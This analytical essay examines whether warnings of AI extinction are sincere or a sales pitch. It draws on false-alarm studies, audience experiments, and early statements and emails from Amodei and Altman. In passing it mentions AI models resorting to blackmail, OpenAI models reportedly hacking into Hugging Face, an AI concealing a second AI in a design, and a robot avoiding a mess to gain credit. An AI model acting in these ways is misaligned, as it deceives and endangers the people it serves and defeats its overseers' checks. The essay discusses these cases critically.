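Earlier warnings about other dangers might provide a base rate for how often such warnings turn out to be wrong. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature on science policy for cases that people had called false alarms. Hansen and Tickner discuss the results in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had regulated something as a precaution and the regulation later proved unnecessary.

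They found 88 alleged false alarms, and only four met the definition:

- the American response to swine flu in 1976, when the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came
- restrictions on saccharin, an artificial sweetener
- restrictions on food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation
- measures against southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease

Hansen and Tickner put most of the other 84 cases into four groups: real risks, risks that were still scientifically unresolved, alarms that had never led to regulation, and rules that had reduced one risk while increasing another. They conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. The four false alarms they did find mostly cost money, although the swine flu campaign also led to some deaths.

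All 88 cases are warnings that someone had called false. By Hansen and Tickner's definition, 4 of them, or about 5 percent, were false. That figure measures how often the accusers were right, so it doesn't show that warnings about AI are probably true. Warnings that everyone quickly forgot would probably never have entered the collection, and the unresolved cases could still turn out to be false alarms.

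The definition causes another problem for AI. Governments have so far passed few strict laws to prevent an AI catastrophe, so even if the warnings about extinction are completely wrong, most of them would count as alarms that never led to regulation rather than as false alarms. People can also dispute which risks are real. Regulators often assume the highest plausible exposure to a chemical to be safe, and anyone who treats the resulting estimate as the true harm will find very few false alarms.

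The hazards were also different. Many were chemicals, foods or diseases that already existed, so researchers could measure exposure and look for people or animals that had become ill. They cannot do this for superintelligence, which has not been built.

Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies that make it. With leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, outsiders gave the warnings and the companies resisted them. Experts warned about lead in petrol in 1925, but for decades the industry and the researchers it paid were the main source of information about it. At Minamata, the chemical company Chisso hindered research into the poisoning its factory was causing. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases offer little guidance on how far to trust a warning that comes from the product's own maker.

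## What experiments show about the effect of warnings on audiences

People who argue about AI warnings often assume they know how audiences react. Many critics think talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does or makes AI seem more impressive. Amodei thinks an extreme tone puts people off. Researchers can test such claims by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers.

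### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Two political scientists, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), report the largest test of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

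The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
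| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
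| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, they should have lowered the ratings of those harms. Only one of the seven results for present harms is negative, a fall of 0.42 in the second study, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce it. Judging by the unadjusted p-value, the true effect there probably lay between a fall of 0.18 and a rise of 0.40. All the effects are small. A rise of 0.28, for example, is 7 percent of the length of the 1-to-5 scale. People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

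The experiments are a weak test of the distraction claim, because a survey question about biased algorithms reminds participants of a problem they might otherwise have stopped thinking about. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could give high ratings to all of them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank harms by impact, which forces a choice, but they used the separate ratings to judge the distraction claim. A harder test would be to show people the headlines, wait a week, and then ask them to list their worries about AI in blank spaces, the format Rethink Priorities used in Britain to ask about causes of extinction.

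### Lawmakers, funders and newsrooms

Critics can also reply that their main concern was always institutions, not individual readers. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* examines. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears about human extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. A person can easily worry about two things at once, but committees have limited time for hearings and funders have limited money for grants.

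The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that warnings about long-term risks don't distract individuals from present ones, but leaves open whether such warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes also limited her conclusion, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

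The reply about institutions still needs evidence, and some versions of it leave out a step. One version holds that talk of extinction brings hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more afraid. Even if the talk did bring in money, critics would have to show that the money made anyone neglect present harms. The paper concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from those harms.

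Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 extinction statement and an international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. A present harm therefore seems to have raised public interest in regulation more than the warnings about extinction did. This counts against the view that extinction has displaced all other concerns in the public's mind. Trippenbach and colleagues want stronger AI rules and were looking for messages that would win support for them.

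The public's searches can't show what lawmakers do. Researchers could send randomly chosen legislative offices a briefing on extinction, a briefing on present harms, or neither, and then ask each office to divide ten hours of hearings among AI topics. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

### Whether warnings make AI seem more impressive

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, which gives the critics some support. In the second study, the researchers also measured how powerful people thought AI was, but they didn't report the result in their article. And someone may believe AI could cause a disaster without believing it would be good at teaching a child or treating a patient.

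*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that second belief. The study analysed answers from 815 Americans, 97 of whom read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. The packet contained seven or eight pages from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on models that resorted to blackmail. Everyone answered questions before and after reading.

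After reading, the Doomsday readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. But they became no more likely overall to think that AI would match or replace doctors, teachers, other experts and human company. They chose the answer favouring AI about 20 percent of the time both before and after reading. For this overall measure, the data fitted no change about seven times better than a change (a Bayes factor of about seven).

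Answers to one of the six questions behind that average did change. The share of readers who thought AI would put human experts out of a job rose by about 9 percentage points, but there were too few readers for the evidence to be conclusive. A larger study might find that warnings make AI seem more competent in some ways.

The other participants read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Their views of AI's effect on society improved slightly, by 0.05 to 0.13 points. Compared with these readers, the warnings probably made a difference of about half a point. The neutral articles were also part of the main experiment, which tested whether describing AI in human terms, for instance by writing that a model "thinks", changes readers' opinions. It made little or no difference. Critics often object to this kind of language because they believe it inflates AI's abilities,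 but an article's content seems to affect opinions much more than such wording does, at least after a single reading.

News of impressive advances in AI doesn't necessarily make people trust it either. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports a spring 2024 experiment with 1,491 people from a panel representative of American adults. Some read about AI advances in language, medicine and dating, and others read about advances in the same fields that didn't involve AI. People trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. For language, where the text described GPT-4, fear explained more of the gap than any other factor the researchers tested.

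### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote it, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and describe the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

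They could match both sets of answers for 89 people. When estimating the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded, 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. People who knew less about the subject changed more.

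| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern is plausible, since people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again, but the fall among the experts came from only two people. It is also unclear who was an expert, because attendees rated their own familiarity, and did so after the event.

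The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of everything else about the evening. People who have just listened to an author for an hour may want to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would be about 4 points instead of 6. The second survey came straight after the event, and nobody knows how many of the 29 still held their new opinion a month later.

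The book's title is about as extreme as a warning can be, yet none of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject lowered their estimates. This seems to count against the idea that extreme warnings repel newcomers, although anyone repelled by the title could have chosen not to attend.

### Tone and subject

A randomised experiment avoids that problem, because the researcher decides who reads what. For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read a frightening article about catastrophic risks from AI, another read a hopeful article about efforts to reduce them, and a third read one that moved from fear to hope. The fourth, a control group, read none of these.

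The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. Nine percent of its readers gave the risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Readers found it less credible than the hopeful article, as Amodei would expect, but the fear it caused more than offset this. The article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development.

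All three articles increased support for a federal AI agency, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. An automated summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum says that hope creates greater support for regulation, but the results don't establish that. Each tone also had only one article, so something other than tone could explain the differences. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

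People who want the public to act may still do better to talk about something other than extinction. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 randomly chosen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

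This result is compatible with Johanna's. She measured whether an article about catastrophe changed people's minds compared with no article, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues measured which of several messages people preferred. Their method has to rank some message last, even if every message would persuade people to sign a petition. They also relied on what people said would move them, and they tested only three messages per theme, so one bad sentence could greatly lower a theme's average. A single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real did this to the average for mental health.

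### Who gives the warning

In a survey of Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources people said they trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists, while one in five people trusted nobody. But people may not respond to warnings in the way their survey answers suggest. An experiment could test this by attributing the same extinction warning to a company's chief executive, an academic or a former employee and comparing the reactions. No results from such an experiment seem to have been published.

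*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the closest design, an April 2026 experiment in China. It showed 635 adults a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to one of six sources, including AI companies, scientists, governments and an AI itself. Zhang measured how credible people found the post and how much they trusted AI before and after seeing it. The data release gives no results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large difference between any two sources, roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. Chinese readers may also see AI companies differently than American readers do.

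Experiments on other subjects suggest that people discount speakers they think are biased. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, showed economists and ordinary Americans descriptions of research papers and randomly varied the authors' conflicts of interest. A conflict reduced trust in an economics paper's conclusions by 30 percent on average. The amount of money made little difference, with trust falling by 37 percent when an author had received a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44 percent when the sum was $1 million. In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, and a short message that it was biased against the person's party made it 28 percent less persuasive.

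A chief executive who says his product might kill people is a harder case, because listeners have to decide where his interest lies. They may trust the warning more than an outsider's if they think it will hurt sales, but distrust it as much as any other self-interested claim if they think it is a clever advertisement. In the conflict-of-interest experiment, economists trusted a finding 4 percent more when it went against the author's academic interests, so speaking against one's own interest may raise trust much less than having a conflict of interest lowers it.

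Focus groups give some hints about how warnings about AI affect audiences. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played pro-safety scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had hacked into Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard about. The new script worked much better, and many participants were horrified.

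The second script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it dropped a poorly received argument that AI makes people stupid. The groups were small and Engagious didn't assign people to the scripts at random, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the incident. But the result makes sense, because listeners don't have to trust Altman's motives to be alarmed by a break-in. In the first round, participants also supported all six of the proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so someone who only wanted those policies might not need to convince anybody of the extinction risk.

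### The missing experiment on sales

None of these experiments tested whether warnings of doom make people more likely to buy an AI product, which is what many critics mean when they call the warnings marketing. Some journalists think the warnings may instead put consumers off. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that portraying AI as dangerous helps companies raise money but is "a scary pitch to consumers". Fortune (2026) suggests that Amodei's approach may be turning AI's users against Anthropic. One Anthropic television advertisement opened on a burning house and showed rows of tombstones, and Altman said he had thought it was satire.

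Experiments on trust partly support the journalists. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information, 384 participants saw warnings about the risks of relying on language models and 116 saw none. Average trust was 2.73 among those who saw warnings and 3.13 among the rest, a moderate difference. But the warnings did not significantly change people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a model. A warning about wrong medical answers also gives people a direct reason to avoid the product, whereas a warning about superintelligence might make the company's engineers seem brilliant.

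A proper test would need at least four randomly assigned groups:

1. people who see a chief executive's warning that the company's future models could cause a catastrophe
2. people who see the same warning from an academic with no stake in the company
3. people who see the chief executive describe the same abilities without mentioning danger
4. people who see something unrelated to AI

The researchers would then offer everyone a subscription at the normal price and count who paid, since people often say they would buy things that they don't buy. If the first group bought more than the third, the mention of danger would be helping to sell the product. If the first and third groups bought about equally often, and both bought more than the fourth, people would be responding to the abilities, and the company could leave out the danger without losing customers. The difference between the first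 two groups would show whether the warning's effect on sales depends on who gives it.

If 5 percent of the fourth group subscribed, such a test would need about 8,000 people per group, or 32,000 in all, to detect a rate of 6 percent in another group. That is expensive for a university but easy for a company that already shows different advertisements to millions of people. Investors and corporate buyers would need separate experiments, because they may be willing to pay for the same power that frightens consumers.

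## The charge that warnings are a sales pitch, and what leaders said before they had a product

Nobody seems to have tested whether warnings of doom sell AI products, so critics who call them a sales pitch mostly argue that the people issuing them stand to gain money, attention or favorable laws. Old documents can help check whether that motive explains the warnings, because several of today's company leaders discussed the danger before they had anything to sell.

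### Three ways to profit from fear

The blogger Scott Alexander sorts the accusations into three kinds. Critics accuse companies of warning about danger to advertise how powerful their AI is, of talking about the distant future to distract people from present harms, or of frightening governments into rules that shut out competitors. He thinks all three accusations are "clearly false".

The word for the first accusation, "criti-hype", comes from Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. Richard Seymour quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). If a company boasts that its app can read people's minds and a critic warns that mind-reading apps threaten democracy, they disagree about whether the app is good, but both tell the public that it works. Vinsel discussed the idea in Vice's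 podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

Seymour applies the word to AI companies themselves, which stretches its meaning a little, because a company that warns about its own product is both the seller and the critic. He argues that insiders who talk of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. But he accepts that the Anthropic employees who warned of extinction in September 2026 believed what they said.

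Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, also thinks a sincere warning can help sell AI. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), he writes that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising" and that it helps the sale "intentional or not". He reasons that an AI able to wipe out civilization can surely handle work emails.

This doesn't follow, since a virus could wipe out civilization but couldn't help with emails. Buyers might still draw that inference, but Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that companies rely on it. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Commercials like these advertise help with organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter. Anthropic's advertisement with the tombstones looks like an exception. Investors may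 be a better audience for frightening claims, and The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that the companies issue their warnings while raising historic amounts of capital.

The second accusation is that warnings misdirect attention. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the threat of an apocalypse misleads both opposition and regulation. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), wants people to look at the damage AI is already doing. The magazine adds that exaggerated claims about AI's abilities have encouraged its use in war and health care before it was ready. But boasts seem more likely than warnings to encourage premature use, because a general who really believed that AI might turn on people should be slower to give it weapons. The experiments on headlines found little sign that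 talk of extinction distracts ordinary readers, though they couldn't test its effect on legislatures.

The left is divided over this. A day after Seymour's article appeared in Jacobin, the magazine published a reply by Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips objects to people who dismiss the dangers as hype or demonize whistleblowers as "tech bros", and wants unions and governments to confront the dangers together.

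The third accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Alexander considers this the most popular accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and a technology investor, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". That June, Jensen Huang had complained that Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Matthew Petti's libertarian version in Reason, *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), argues that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. Large companies could benefit from such decisions even if everyone's fear were sincere.

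The three accusations don't fit together very well. A company that wants lawmakers to ignore its present faults shouldn't invite them to write a licensing law, and a company that wants cautious businesses as customers shouldn't tell them that the product might kill everyone. A company could tell investors, lawmakers and customers different things, but then critics would need to show that it does.

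Each accusation also has a strong form, in which leaders deliberately exaggerate the danger, and a weak form, in which the warnings happen to help them. Proof that a leader was sincere would refute only the strong form. Seymour and Serazio mostly defend the weak form, so Alexander's evidence that leaders mean what they say leaves much of their case unrefuted.

### Amodei's argument with Yudkowsky in 2013

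Alexander's second piece of evidence is that company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. His main example is a conversation on 27 October 2013 about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky works. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. OpenAI did not exist, and Anthropic would not be founded for more than seven years. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript.

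The transcript shows that Amodei took the subject seriously when he had no AI company to promote, but not that he gave the same warnings then. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, opened by saying that he, Amodei and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's bad strategy. The summary that MIRI (2014) published with the transcript lists six disagreements in which Amodei took a side, each time against Yudkowsky.

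One was about an AI that makes people happy as long as that is the only way it can make them smile. Yudkowsky thought that once such an AI became powerful enough, it might cover the universe with smiley faces, and its programmers would discover its real goal too late. Amodei found this implausible. He said the AI would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy to make them smile in the first place, so it would be strange for its goal to be so crude. He suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might first make some mistake that disabled them, and that there might be "some correlation between the AI being safe" and its working at all.

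They also argued about whether people could inspect an AI's plans. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to design a protein factory that would cure malaria, and getting back a design that hid a second AI under a harmless label. Amodei expected tools for reading the first AI's internal state to reveal the second one, and he called the ease of such inspection the "linchpin" of their disagreement.

Amodei accepted that an AI's values might go wrong when its circumstances changed, particularly if nobody had designed it to be safe. He also thought it would be dangerous for an AI to plan around how humans would respond to what it told them. But he was much more optimistic about other people than he is now. He and Karnofsky thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues. On biotechnology, he said that officials at DARPA, the American military's research agency, were more worried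 than he thought was justifiable, though ten years later he was warning the Senate about biological attacks.

Amodei became more alarmed after 2013, and he also co-founded a company. His stake in the company could explain the alarm, but so could changes in AI that would worry anyone who honestly held his 2013 views. Large neural networks turned out to be very hard to inspect, which removed the reassurance he had called the linchpin, and governments acted more slowly than he had expected. The transcript doesn't show which explanation is right. It does show that he didn't take up the subject to promote Anthropic, although his reputation among people who worried about AI probably helped him recruit and raise money later.

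### Safety work and office politics

In 2016, while at Google, Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used a cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, for instance, or avoid seeing a mess so that it would get credit for a clean room. Amodei and his co-authors avoided relying on extreme scenarios about superintelligence because they thought these led to imprecise speculation. The choice of such an ordinary example suggests that he wasn't trying to make AI sound thrillingly powerful.

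By July 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI. Alexander quotes a podcast in which Amodei said he mainly worked on safety, and that the safety team "so far" consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. He also worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to be first, and hoped that they could cooperate instead. This is close to what he said in September 2026 when he called for slower development, and it supports Alexander's claim better than the 2013 transcript does.

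That year Amodei, Christiano and colleagues, looking for a way to teach AI what people want, also showed that a simulated robot could learn to do a backflip from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Research that makes a model follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell, and OpenAI later used a version of the method to make ChatGPT more helpful. Some of the best evidence of Amodei's interest in safety is therefore also part of the product's history.

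Others at OpenAI had different priorities. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as a policy and ethics adviser. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of a presentation in which Hedley suggested that AI laboratories might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley remembered Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, repeatedly asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" The quotation rests on Hedley's memory of a meeting years earlier. According to Alexander, such incidents turned Amodei against Brockman, and the two led rival factions, of which Brockman's usually won.

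Alexander presents Amodei as the leader of the side that cared about safety, but Amodei had ambitions of his own. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that they advised him before he joined OpenAI against his "relentless push to scale AIs up". They note that this push led to large language models. Amodei therefore feared a race while promoting the method that made one possible. He then left OpenAI and helped found another competitor. His fear didn't stop him from doing these things, but that doesn't show it was false.

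### Altman's blog and the OpenAI emails

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill every human. In a second post, he called for governments to regulate the technology. He was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, so he wasn't disinterested, but he had no AI laboratory to promote.

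On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed that the mission be to create "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". These private emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

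These emails are evidence against the claim that the warnings began as advertising, because no customer could read them. They also show rivalry from the beginning. About three months after calling the technology perhaps the greatest threat to humanity, Altman proposed building it before Google did.

Private emails aren't always candid, however. Musk was rich, and he had publicly called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" the year before, so a person who wanted his money had good reason to sound frightened. Musk's own lawsuit now claims that Altman exploited this concern to win his support. The emails are also a selection, since each side in a lawsuit prefers to publish what helps its case.

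By September 2017 the founders were suspicious of one another. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He feared that the structure Musk wanted could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, even though they had founded OpenAI partly to prevent anyone from using that technology to become a dictator. He also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive. They all seem to have believed that the technology would be immensely powerful, and several wanted to be in charge of it. This fits the grandiosity complaint better than the hype complaint.

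Altman's later statements varied with his audience. Yudkowsky and Soares note in their supplement that when he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed risks such as privacy, disinformation and economic disruption but left out the threat he had described in 2015. Two weeks after his Senate testimony, he signed the statement on extinction. If he had been using fear of extinction to obtain favourable rules, the Senate was the obvious place to mention it. But he also asked the senators for a licensing system, which someone seeking regulatory capture might want. The documents make it likely that he was sincere in 2015, but they also make it harder to learn much from what he has said since.

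Sincere fear can be a reason to build faster. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticizes a plan that Alexander wants to keep available. Under this plan, the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as quickly as possible, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin thinks this is much the same as an openly nationalistic plan to dominate the technology. Both plans rest on the reasoning that AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so the good guys should hurry. Altman reasoned similarly in his email about Google. If Buterin is right, a leader's sincerity should reassure people less than Alexander suggests.

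### People with different interests

If warnings were mainly a way to make money, people with no money at stake should be less worried. But Alexander says experts outside the companies are "just as concerned". The table compares some people on both sides of the argument.

| Person | Interest | View |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio | academic, not employed by a frontier AI company | AI could have a "catastrophic impact" |
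| Geoffrey Hinton | left Google in 2023 to speak about the risks | 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | left OpenAI in 2024, risking about $2 million in equity | about 80% chance that AI kills everyone |
| Arvind Narayanan | academic | catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk |
| Emily Bender | academic | the warnings distract from existing harms |
| Dario Amodei | runs Anthropic | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
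| Yann LeCun | runs an AI company worth $3 billion | not worried |
| Jensen Huang | sells chips to AI companies | 0% chance of the world ending by 2030 |

Both sides include academics and people with a great deal of money at stake, which refutes the claim that only sellers are worried. It doesn't show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because famous names are a poor sample. Alexander cites Hinton, Bengio and LeCun as the three "godfathers" of modern AI, but three people, one of whom dissents, can't show how opinion divides among thousands.

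The AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers is better evidence because, according to Alexander, most were academics with no company affiliation. Even if worried researchers were more likely to reply, it shows widespread concern outside the companies. But nobody seems to have put the same question to a random sample of company staff, so the survey can't show whether insiders are more or less worried than outsiders.

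Hinton isn't a perfect example of an unaffiliated scientist either, because he worked at Google for a decade. But he quit to speak more freely, and a scientist who says his life's work may have been a mistake isn't obviously promoting it. Fame could motivate him and Bengio, but it could also motivate their critics.

Former employees who gave up money provide stronger evidence of sincerity. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, although he thought this might cost him his equity. Alexander says that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up millions of dollars. Someone faking concern could hope for fame or a book contract, but would usually keep the shares. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50 percent. He has now joined OpenAI's board, so he is no longer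 an outsider.

Public resignations are a highly selective sample, though, because reporters interview people who left out of fear, not those who left for ordinary reasons such as a shorter commute. The resignations show that some well-informed people are sincerely afraid, but not how common the fear is.

In a rough impression of opinion inside the companies, Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes him in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Senior employees may be more concerned because they know more about future models. But they also usually own more shares, and many joined when Anthropic was small and recruited heavily among people who already feared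 AI. Comparing employees who have similar access to the models but very different shareholdings could help separate these explanations.

### Executives who dismiss the danger

If talk of extinction is good for business, executives at the largest technology companies should use it too, but most have played down the danger. In a 2016 interview, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving. Musk was the clearest exception, and Sundar Pichai has since called the underlying risk "pretty high".

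In *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz describes a private dinner in 2014 at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to stop warning about AI. Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would think companies like Facebook might do harm with it. So at least one powerful executive thought such warnings were bad for his business.

But large companies have different interests from start-ups. In 2014 Facebook already had a profitable business that regulators could damage. A laboratory without revenue has less to lose and must persuade investors to give it billions, so the same warning could harm Facebook and help OpenAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have also invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and could profit from those laboratories' warnings without repeating them. The large companies' silence is therefore good evidence against a conspiracy by the whole industry, but only weak evidence about any one laboratory.

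People who sell the most advanced AI might also have an innocent reason to worry more than people who sell telephones. Someone who thinks AI will remain an ordinary tool has little reason to found a company to build superintelligence, so the founders are likely to be people who expect it to transform the world, and that belief could make them both want to build it and fear it. Warnings would then be common among these founders even if the warnings never helped to sell anything.

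### What a warning shows about the speaker

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 200 leaders are sincere, meaning that they believe the danger is serious. If 80 percent of the sincere leaders and 40 percent of the others warn the public, 80 sincere leaders and 40 insincere ones will warn. A leader who warns would then have about a 67 percent chance of being sincere (80 out of 120), compared with 50 percent for leaders overall.

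Now suppose that warnings become more profitable. Insincere leaders will issue them more often, and each warning will reveal less.

| How often insincere leaders warn | Chance that a leader who warns is sincere |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 89% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 46% |

If 80 percent of both sincere and insincere leaders would warn about AI, a warning is no evidence either way about the speaker's sincerity. If 95 percent of insincere leaders would warn, but still only 80 percent of sincere ones, a warning counts slightly against the speaker, because the few leaders who stay silent are more likely to be sincere.

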